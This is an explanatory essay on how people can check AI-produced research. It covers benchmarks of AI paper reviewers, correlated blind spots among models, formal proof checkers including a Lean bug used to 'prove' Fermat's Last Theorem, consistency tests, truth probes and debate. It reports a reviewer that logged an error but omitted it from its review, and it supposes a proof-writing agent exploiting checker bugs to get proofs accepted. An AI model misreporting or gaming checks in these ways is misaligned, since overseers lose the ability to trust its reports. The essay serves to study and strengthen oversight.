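To measure how much reviewers miss, researchers give them papers with known errors. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, and called the benchmark SPOT. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error. The models also missed different kinds of errors. Given four attempts, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, while GPT-4.1 found 44% of the duplicated images.

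Several studies planted errors in real papers instead, and newer models found most of them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics, and tested six models with OpenAIReview, a program that goes through a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also ran the reviewers on unaltered copies to measure false alarms.

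| Study | Errors | Found by best system | Found by all systems together | False alarms by best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real | 21.1% | not given | up to 94% of objections |
| Nguyen and colleagues | planted, eight fields | 71.6% | 83.3% (six models) | not measured |
| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | 71% | 93% | not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted, astrophysics | 70.6% | not given | 2.8% of objections |
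| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted, machine learning | 81.1% | not given | 13.0% of objections |

The jump from 21% to more than 70% overstates the progress by an unknown amount, because the studies tested different kinds of errors. The original authors, and often journal reviewers, had missed the errors in SPOT, many of which involved images. Language models made most of the planted errors in the other studies, and they may tend to make errors that other language models notice.

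Reviewers also vary widely around the average. With the same one-sentence prompt, Zubeldia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Two small models trained specifically to review papers caught less than 3%. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports that, in a separate test on 115 papers with one planted error each, its own small model caught 27% of the errors and the reviewer built into AI-Scientist-v2, an automated research system, caught 21%. ProReviewer sometimes noted an error in its working log but left it out of the review, so overseers may need the reviewer's logs as well as the author's.

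The false-alarm rates are less certain than the detection rates. Panels of language models judged the objections about citations and general issues, so a panel that shares a reviewer's misconception will count a false alarm as a real problem. Software checked the objections about numbers and mathematics. It rejected 67% of the leading systems' objections to the mathematics in the machine learning papers and 30% of those in the astrophysics papers.

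Omissions were the hardest errors to find. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. For instance, he removed one paper's disclosures about preregistration and its statement that the study reported all its measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had tried other measures, but no system did. Sol made the same kind of omission when it didn't mention its reruns, since nothing on the page is wrong.

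### Are AI reviewers already better than people?

A good argument for AI review is that human reviewers also miss many errors. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues published an experiment in which they sent reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* papers that each contained nine major planted errors. At the start of the study, reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors per paper, or 29%. The best AI systems now find more than twice that share in comparable tests, for about a dollar or less per paper when using a single model.

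The comparison is indirect, however. The *BMJ* reviewers read different papers with different errors, and they were advising an editor, not trying to list every mistake. None of the three large tests from 2026 also gave the altered papers to human reviewers. A fair test would give human and AI reviewers the same altered papers and the same instructions.

Nguyen and colleagues offer another argument, based on papers submitted to two machine learning conferences in 2021 and 2022. They paired strong papers with weak ones, judging strength by citations, acceptance decisions and human reviewers' scores. The best AI system wrote more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs, although nobody had asked it to rate the papers. But the pairs came from opposite extremes, such as the 30 papers with the highest scores and the 30 with the lowest, while editors need the most help with papers in between.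 The papers were also old enough that the models' training data may have included information about their reception.

Human and AI reviewers also commented on different things. People wrote 39% of all comments in the study but 80% of those on novelty and other questions about the whole paper. The AI systems wrote about two-thirds of the comments on experiments and mathematics. When the team put its reviewing program online, users liked 407 comments and disliked 283, though they voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw. A language model classified 109 of the disliked comments as false alarms.

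The evidence is therefore good reason to use AI to search papers for technical errors, and probably to prefer it to a busy human reviewer for that task. It is much less informative about whether AI can judge if a question was worth asking or if an experiment could answer it.

### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss a given error 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

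Now suppose that 20% of errors are invisible to all of the reviewers, perhaps because finding them requires the logs. Each reviewer still misses 30% of all errors if it misses 12.5% of the visible ones, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. Together the three now miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20.2%, and ten such reviewers would still miss about 20%.

The reviewers' individual records can't distinguish these two cases, but their combined approval is much stronger evidence when their misses are independent. Suppose half of all reports contain one serious error, and the reviewers never raise false alarms. One approval lowers the chance of an error from 50% to 23%. Two more approvals lower it to 2.6% if the misses are independent, but only to 17% if the reviewers share the blind spot.

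Comparing the reviewers' lists doesn't reveal the blind spot either. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping twice and counting how many animals turn up both times, and the same method can estimate the number of errors in a text. If two of the reviewers with the blind spot each find 70 of 100 errors, about 61 will be on both lists. The estimate is then 70 × 70 / 61, or about 80, which is the number of errors these reviewers are able to see. It leaves out the 20 errors in the blind spot.

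The tests with planted errors suggest that such blind spots are common. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran in OpenAIReview each missed between 28% and 67% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, only about 0.7% of the errors would have gone undetected by all six, but 16.7% did. Some of those may not have been errors, because the team checked 40 of its planted errors by hand and judged two invalid and five ambiguous. In Litvak's test, if misses had been independent, there would have been roughly a 1.5% chance that all eleven entries on his leaderboard would miss even one of the same errors, but they all missed the same seven. Several entries were versions of the same model, which explains part of the overlap.

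### When models give the same wrong answer

Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote could not show which model to believe.

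*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found substantial agreement between them even when both were wrong. In one dataset, a model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the paper identified no public connection between them. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. One possible reason is that they miss only the hard questions, which each have one especially tempting wrong answer.

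*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges tend to give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own. So even a judge from a different company may favour a report because it contains errors the judge would have made.

Unanimous disagreement with an official answer can also mean that the answer is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested were marked wrong on. On one question with ten options, all 37 picked the same answer, which the key marked wrong. Counting votes can't show whether the models shared a misconception or the answer key contained a mistake.

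Pooling objections works better than voting on answers because someone can check an objection. If one reviewer in six points to a faulty equation, it doesn't matter that the other five overlooked it. But pooling also collects false alarms. If three reviewers each independently and wrongly object to 10% of sound reports, 27% of sound reports will receive at least one objection. An overseer who acts only when at least two of the three object will lower this to 2.8%. But if each reviewer misses 30% of errors, the overseer will then miss 21.6% of errors instead of 2.7%, even when the reviewers' misses are independent.

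### Making reviewers more independent

The cheapest step is to use different models. The best model in Litvak's test cost about $0.30 per paper, and pooling all the general-purpose models raised the number of errors found from 71 to 91. Sorting through the results takes more work. The best model alone made 512 comments on ten papers, and nobody checked how many were correct.

Reviewers that use different methods can help more, but even independent reviewers are of limited use when each is weak. Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewer called Skepthical that has to download the cited papers and compare them with the claims. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which wrote short programs to check the numbers. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical missed 20% of the numerical errors and Claude Code missed 9%. Their misses were almost uncorrelated, so only about 2% of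 the errors would escape both. Their misses were also almost uncorrelated for faulty citations, but Skepthical missed 53% and Claude Code missed 73%, so about 40% would escape both.

A reviewer also has to use the method it has been given. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. With only a one-sentence prompt, it also wrote no programs and caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors, compared with 61.0% with a longer prompt. Skepthical's required checks brought its cost to $2.41 per paper, about seven times that of the cheapest reviewer whose cost the team measured. The checks gave it no clear advantage on the machine learning papers, possibly because the other models' training already covered that literature well.

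New data can expose errors that no reader could find in the report, such as a faulty measuring instrument or an unlucky sample, but collecting it usually means paying for another study. Different incentives also matter, because a company that wants to publish a result or release a product has reasons to accept a favourable review. An outside reviewer has less to gain from approval, but needs access to code and logs that companies may want to keep secret. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, can't be trusted on its own, and describes three kinds of failure that reviewers found when they could also examine the research files.

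An overseer can measure how well any combination of reviewers works by planting known errors in some reports, mixing those with ordinary reports, and counting how many of the planted errors no reviewer catches. The three reviewers with the shared blind spot would all miss about 20 of 100 planted errors if a fifth of those errors fell in the blind spot. The margin of error on that 20% would be about 8 percentage points either way with 100 planted errors, and about 18 with only 20.

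Planting good errors takes work. The models found Litvak's first set too easily, so he made the errors subtler and deleted passages as well as altering them. He also points out that publishing a set of planted errors destroys its value as a test. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) automates the process by inserting contradictions into papers, but concedes that its benchmark is not entirely safe from exploitation. A reviewer with internet access could, for instance, compare the altered paper with the published original.

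Planted errors don't measure false alarms, so people also have to check a sample of the reviewers' objections. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, checked 316 objections to 60 papers by hand.

The measured miss rate applies only to the kinds of error someone thought to plant. For research by AI agents, the planted errors should include discrepancies between the report and the records behind it. An overseer could add a failed run to the logs, leave the report unchanged, and see whether any reviewer asks why the report doesn't mention it.

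## Proofs and certificates that can be checked without being understood

Hiring more reviewers won't catch errors that fall in a blind spot they all share. Some results can be checked without relying on a reviewer's judgement, because they come with a certificate or formal proof that a program can verify. The check doesn't depend on who or what produced the result.

### Factors that anyone can multiply

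The company RSA Security used to publish large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenge people to find the primes. One of these numbers, RSA-896, has 270 digits. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives its two 135-digit factors, which he found with Claude on September 19, 2026. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describes Weis as an Anthropic researcher who used idle graphics processors (GPUs). Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the search then took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

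Checking the factors of RSA-896 takes one multiplication. A computer does it almost instantly, while doing it by hand takes about 18,000 single-digit products, or a few days of work. The last three digits are easy to check by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 = 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. Two wrong numbers could match three digits by luck, but if all 270 digits match, the numbers are factors.

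Earlier that month, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he claimed, perhaps as a joke, to have used only pencil and paper, and that accounts conflicted on whether AI had helped. People could confirm the factor by dividing, whatever method he used. But the division doesn't show how he found it, just as multiplying Weis's factors doesn't show how much of the work Claude did, so an overseer who wants to know what AI can do needs other evidence.

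Some questions have a short certificate for one answer but not for the other. Heule, Kullmann and Marek asked whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, and a list of their colours proves it. It is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, but the proof has to rule out every possible colouring and takes up 200 terabytes.

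Other findings have no short certificate. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how Claude found an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, Claude had the main idea after about three days, but Anthropic's researchers needed hundreds of hours to validate the attack and write it up. An attack that would take too much computing to carry out exists only as a method and an estimate of the computing required, and somebody has to check both.

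### How a proof checker works

A formal proof, as a glossary from the Swiss university EPFL defines it, is a finite sequence of sentences. Each one is an axiom, an assumption or the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier sentences. Here is a very small one:

1. If *n* is divisible by 4, then *n* is divisible by 2. (Assumption)
2. If *n* is divisible by 2, then *n*² is divisible by 4. (Assumption)
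3. *n* is divisible by 4. (Assumption)
4. *n* is divisible by 2. (From 1 and 3)
5. *n*² is divisible by 4. (From 2 and 4)

The proof uses only one rule, that "if A, then B" and "A" together allow "B". To check line 4, a program confirms that line 1 has the form "if A, then B", that line 3 matches A and that line 4 matches B. The program needs no information about divisibility and would accept the same proof with nonsense words in place of the mathematical ones.

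Suppose somebody assumes that *n*² is divisible by 4 and cites line 2 to conclude that *n* is divisible by 2. The conclusion is true, but the program will reject the step because the rule doesn't work backwards. A persuasive explanation won't change that, so the author has to supply steps that the rules allow.

Systems such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle have richer rules but work on the same principle. The user, who may be an AI agent, submits a formal statement and a proof. Other software may help fill in the routine steps, but a comparatively small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. Only the kernel has to be correct, because it will reject any bad steps the other software produces. In *Automation and Validation*, the consultant John D. Cook says that Lean, Rocq and Isabelle can check formal proofs produced by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

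The drawback of formal proofs used to be the effort of writing them. Mathematicians leave out steps that their readers will find obvious, but a formal proof has to include every step. With AI agents, writing one takes far less effort.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and other long proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent a year closing it, partly with Richard Taylor, and published a 129-page proof in 1995.

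In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents translated a simplified version of that proof into Lean in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the result has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. That is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the community library it builds on. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that people wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the goal, though they sometimes commented on priorities. The agents usually checked one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early. Lean would have rejected any proof of a false statement, but the agents could have wasted days looking for one.

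Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to do the same job. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Mathematicians had already accepted Wiles's proof for three decades.

A formal check is more useful for a proof like the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem lists them all: a few infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. A 2015 article in Scientific American put the proof at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, scattered across hundreds of papers by more than 100 authors. Daniel Gorenstein announced its completion in 1983, but one large part was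 missing until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published it in 2004. Until then, the proof didn't establish the theorem, though the theorem could still have been true. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker use this history to study how mathematicians rely on trust and consensus.

Formal checks matter most for new results, which experts have not yet had time to examine. Buzzard told Anthropic that checking mathematics written by language models is still typically led by people and very laborious. Anthropic has formalised many of Claude's recent results alongside their proofs and expects the practice to become common. It doesn't think a formal proof should replace an explanation people can follow.

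### What a checked proof leaves open

Cook thinks that people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to have a proof checker fail. When he worked for Amazon's drone programme, he looked into collision-avoidance software that had a formal proof of correctness. The proof assumed, among other things, that two objects flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. Real aircraft turn, climb and meet gusts of wind, so the theorem was true but didn't cover the situations in which people need such software. No proof checker can find this kind of mistake, because it has only the formal statement and not the purpose behind it.

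Fermat's theorem is relatively safe from this problem because its statement is short, and Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that it matched the statement in Mathlib. The classification is harder to state because the formal version needs a definition of every group on the list. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) stated it in Lean without a proof and explicitly defined most of the sporadic groups. A mistake in one definition could turn the statement into a claim about a slightly different list.

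Definitions can also be sound but surprising. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so by convention 2 − 3 = 0. A formula that uses subtraction may therefore mean something its author didn't intend.

An overseer who wants to rely on the final theorem has to understand its statement and the definitions in it, but can skip the intermediate theorems because the kernel has checked them. Anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate theorem has to understand its statement too. In the Fermat project, the agents proved Mazur's theorem and other deep results only in the special cases they needed, so a theorem with a famous name may be much narrower than the original.

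The overseer should also check which axioms a proof uses. Van Doorn's file includes one that makes every proposition true. This was reasonable, since he wanted to write down a statement and omit the proofs, but Lean would also accept a proof that 0 = 1 from that axiom. A Lean command lists the axioms that any theorem depends on. The Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

That command would have exposed a stranger case. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that the security company found with the help of GPT-5.6. Lean has a function that extracts a piece from a string of text. If the piece starts at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text. By combining the two results, Trail of Bits could prove that an empty string equals a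 non-empty one.

Any statement follows from a contradiction. If A is true, then "A or Fermat's theorem" is also true, and if A is also false, Fermat's theorem must be true. Lean accepted a few lines of nonsense as a proof of the theorem in this way. The proof relied on the compiled code, which Lean recorded as a fourth axiom, so the kernel was not at fault. The developers fixed the bug within five days.

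Cook plays down such bugs because a wrong proof would have to be wrong in exactly the way that exploits an unknown error. This argument is good for accidental mistakes but weaker for an AI agent whose training rewards it for getting proofs accepted, since the agent may try many odd approaches and keep whichever one works. Running the proof through separately written checkers, as Anthropic did with two, is a sensible precaution. It helps most if the checkers don't share the same mistakes.

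### Does anyone need to understand the proof?

Philosophers were debating proofs that no human could check in full long before AI could write proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to work through well over a thousand cases. Thomas Tymoczko pointed out in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that no mathematician could survey this proof, meaning read through it and confirm each step. Belief in the theorem therefore rested partly on the reliability of a machine, which is an empirical matter. He argued that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were changing what they meant by a proof.

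Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that long calculations by hand also rest on empirical trust, in the person who does them. The classification supports their point, since anyone who relied on its 15,000 pages was trusting many authors and referees. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, now called Rocq. Mathematicians no longer had to trust Appel and Haken's programs, but they still couldn't survey the proof.

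More recent critics mostly accept that the theorems are true but object that they come with too little understanding. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September 2026, presents a declaration signed by the mathematician Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they write that solving problems is only a tool and proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight", and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could damage the field. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or citing earlier work. A proof checker wouldn't resolve either complaint. The physicist Rikab Gambhir's satire *Why are we even doing all this?* (2026), written after OpenAI released some 700 results, calls them obscure facts that nobody can understand.

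Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes the opposing case in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, that formally verified machine proofs give them more to build on, and that understanding is partly a luxury. In the second response, Levent Doğan agrees with the declaration that understanding matters, but finds it odd for a profession that has long rewarded output to blame machines for producing it efficiently.

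Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, declined to sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, to those who want above all to understand, and value solving problems as a means. He puts himself in the first group and doesn't want to tell its members that their attitude is wrong.

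Henry Cohn's objection is harder to attribute to temperament. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), he argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. The collision-avoidance proof illustrates this, since somebody had to understand how aircraft fly to see that the theorem was about the wrong situation. A checked proof is enough for an overseer who already has the right statement and needs only to know whether it is true, but choosing the statement takes understanding, though not necessarily of the proof.

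### What can be certified in an empirical finding

Most machine-discovered patterns are claims about the world, which can have strong evidence but can't be proved from axioms. For example, the claim that "grin" became a man's word depends on what novelists wrote, which novels survived and whether a program read them correctly. However many novels fit the claim, the ones nobody has examined might not.

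Some of the steps that lead to a machine-discovered pattern can be proved correct. A proof can show that a program carries out the procedure in the methods section for every possible input, provided that someone has written the procedure down formally. Companies already use automated proof where the questions are simple enough. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the software research company Galois, notes that the security controls for Amazon's S3 storage service run an automated proof solver a billion times a day. Calculations can also have certificates, and a proof checker can verify the mathematical theorem behind a statistical test.

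In the Bible code experiment, a proof could have caught the half-dozen errors in the program and guaranteed that it ranked the pairings correctly. But the proof would not have shown whether someone had chosen the names to fit.

A certificate can also help with forking paths. A hash function turns a file into a short code, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same code. If researchers publish the code of their analysis plan before they collect any data, anyone can later confirm that they haven't altered the plan. But researchers could publish codes for ten plans and reveal only the one that worked, so the overseer also needs a register of all the codes.

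For the network that detects a patient's sex in retinal photographs, a proof could in principle show that the answer stays the same under every sufficiently small change to a given photograph, because the network and the size of the change can be defined exactly. An overseer who wants to know whether the answer is correct still has to compare it with the patient's records, since there is no exact definition of "a photograph of a woman's retina" to use in a proof.

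## Consistency tests, decomposition and debate

Many answers from AI systems come with neither a certificate nor a recorded outcome to compare them with. An overseer can still ask a system several related questions and check whether its answers could all be true together. If they couldn't, at least one is wrong.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Suppose an AI system gives one liver drug a 70% chance of passing its trial, a second drug 60%, and both passing 20%. Nobody has run the trials yet, but these figures can't all be right. If the first drug has a 30% chance of failing and the second 40%, the chance that at least one fails is at most 70%, so the chance that both pass must be at least 30%.

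A trader could make money from the contradiction if the system bought and sold tickets at these prices, with each ticket paying $1 if its event happens. The trader sells the system a ticket on each drug for $1.30 in total, buys a ticket on both drugs passing for $0.20, and has $1.10 left. If only one drug passes, the trader pays out $1. If both pass, the trader pays out $2 and collects $1. The trader keeps at least 10 cents whatever happens.

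Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions in AI models' chess evaluations, forecasts and legal judgements. They found a chess program that gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions, and GPT-4 forecasts in which a sports record improved and then got worse. One model granted a defendant bail only after the team added a felony to the defendant's record. Contradictions were rare on ordinary inputs, especially in chess, but a search designed to provoke them found significantly more. A low rate in a random sample is therefore weak evidence that a system will be consistent when someone chooses inputs to exploit it.

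A follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), measures how bad a contradiction is by the profit it would allow. It imagines a market with a $1 subsidy, where prices move as people trade, and calculates the largest profit a trader could guarantee. A forecaster fails a check if that profit is one cent or more. For a forecaster who gives an event probability *a* and its opposite probability *b*, the profit in dollars is

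−2 ln[√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)].

Probabilities of 60% for an event and 50% for its opposite give 0.0102, which just fails. Probabilities of 5% and 99% give 0.0158, even though they add up to only 104%. The formula is stricter near 0 and 1. That makes sense here because 99% for the opposite leaves 1% for the event, and 5% is five times that.

The forecasters that contradicted themselves less also tended to be more accurate once the outcomes were known. The check is therefore a useful early indication of accuracy, since it takes minutes and the outcomes may take years. But it can't show which of the contradictory answers is wrong, and consistent answers can all be wrong. If the system had put the chance of both drugs passing at 42%, its three figures would have been consistent even if neither drug worked. A developer could also train a system to avoid contradictions without making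 its forecasts more accurate.

### Shuffling a translation

No one can check a translation of animal calls against a correct version, but an overseer can at least test whether the parts of a translated conversation follow from one another. Such tests matter because people are quick to find meaning in what animals do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recalls Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs of American Sign Language from Allen and Beatrix Gardner. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which looked like a new compound word, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. Researchers recorded the most impressive examples without considering whether they might have occurred by chance.

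*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a test for AI systems meant to translate animal communication, such as whale calls, into English. The translator is given one animal's turn at a time, without the rest of the conversation. A language model then compares the translated turns in their true order with the same turns in a random order and picks the version that makes more sense. If the translations are made up, they shouldn't make more sense in the true order than in any other, so the model should pick the true order about half the time. If it picks the true order much more often, the translations carry some information about the calls.

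Paradise and colleagues tried this on human languages, where they could compare the translations with English texts. Fifteen OpenAI models translated 100 Wikipedia articles, ten from each of ten languages with small Wikipedias, one paragraph at a time. GPT-5 compared the true order of each translation with ten random orders. Separately, GPT-4 scored each translation against the English article on the same subject. The correlation between the two scores was 0.54 for single articles, 0.96 when averaged by translator and 0.86 when averaged by language. The shuffle test is therefore much better at ranking translators than at judging one translation.

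They also had GPT-5 invent ten languages very different from human ones, meant to be as remote from English as animal communication might be. The correlations were 0.78 for translators and 0.94 for languages. But the translators received a description of each language and the culture of its imaginary speakers, which nobody has for whales. GPT-5 also served as one of the translators and as the judge.

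A false translator could still pass the test. Paradise and colleagues imagine a conversation in which each turn begins with a higher number than the last. A translator that got the numbers right and invented everything else could score perfectly, though anyone who read its output would probably notice. Inventions based on clues in the recording could be harder to spot. If a boat gets louder over time, a translator might turn the engine noise into a fluent story about an approaching storm. A translator that always rendered "food" as "danger" could also produce a coherent conversation about the wrong subject.

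A correct translator can also fail the test. For example, if cows only tell each other where they are, their turns make equally good sense in any order.

### The search for a "truth" direction

Researchers have also looked for consistency inside language models. A model may represent whether a statement is true even when it outputs something else, and a probe that could read this representation would be very useful to an overseer. Such a probe can be trained on statements that people have labelled true or false, but people can't label the statements they most need help with.

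Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They wrote each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's activations for both. A probe turned the activations into two probabilities, *p*⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and *p*⁻ that the "No" version is true. Training adjusted the probe to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

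(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a model's activations other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever a question mentions a city, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. Both terms would then be zero for every question, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is true.

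The proof doesn't show that the search will find such a property in practice. The original method uses a very simple probe, so it can pick up only features that are easy to read from the activations, and truth might be the most prominent of those. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. When they added a character's opinion to the prompt, the search could produce a probe that detected whether an answer agreed with the character. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes the most prominent difference, between the words "Yes" and "No", and assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge. The paper also proposes a way to remove other distracting features.

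Such repairs have not solved the problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods, some using no labels and others learning from labels on much easier questions. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. The team also asked for the factual correctness of statements from a fact-checking website, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning more than by truth.

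The methods worked less well when problems were rare. The team trained them on computer commands that were nearly all safe, then tested whether they could detect malicious ones. Only a probe trained on easy labelled statements did well, with an AUC of 0.87 on the larger of two models but 0.67 on the smaller one. Combining many probes, or mixing label-free training with easy labelled examples, helped in some cases but not reliably.

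These experiments used Llama 3.1 models, which are old by now, but Canavan and colleagues raise a problem that better models won't remove. If people don't have the answers, a method can fail without anybody noticing. More recent work describes two more ways this could happen. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a probe fitted while a model is complying with instructions can't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, even when the truth can still be read from the activations. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained to detect a model's uncertainty failed to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because models can be confidently wrong.

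### Splitting a claim into questions a person can judge

If an AI system cites ten thousand papers to support a conclusion about a drug, an overseer can't judge the whole argument but could judge many of its parts, such as whether a trial assigned patients at random or whether two papers measure scarring in the same way. Decomposition splits a claim into small questions like these and combines the answers to judge the claim.

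In 2018, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, a version for training AI systems. The researcher Beth Barnes explained the method on the podcast AXRP (2021). A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then solves a larger problem by handing parts of it to that model, and a second model learns to imitate the two working together. Repeating this should produce a model that can do what a very large team of people would do, with each member working on one small piece.

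Decomposition assumes that every part of the problem is small enough to judge and that correct answers to the parts add up to a correct answer overall. Even a small error rate on the parts can make the overall answer unreliable. If a conclusion depends on 100 answers, and a judge has an independent 99% chance of being right on each, all 100 will be right only about 37% of the time. Someone also has to ask the right questions. If nobody asks how many analyses the researchers tried before the one they published, correct answers to the other questions won't reveal it.

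### How a debate narrows the question

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system judges who is right. The judge can skip most of the small questions because an opponent chooses which ones matter.

Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The first states the value it gets halfway through. If the second accepts that value, their disagreement must lie in the second half. Otherwise, it must lie in the first. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after 20 rounds only one step is left for the judge to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, in a mathematical model of debate, a judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript even for complex problems.

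Arguments in words can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that writes a large change to a program and an opponent that looks for faults. The opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute moves to a step inside that function, then to a software library the step relies on, and finally to which version of the library the company has installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

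For debate to work, it must be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, and the judge must recognise a good refutation. Early experiments tested these assumptions by having judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that people were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. But this set-up favours debate, because a debater can help just by quoting the relevant passage. Later that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested debates in which the judge could see everything the debaters could, and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

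### Newer tests of debate

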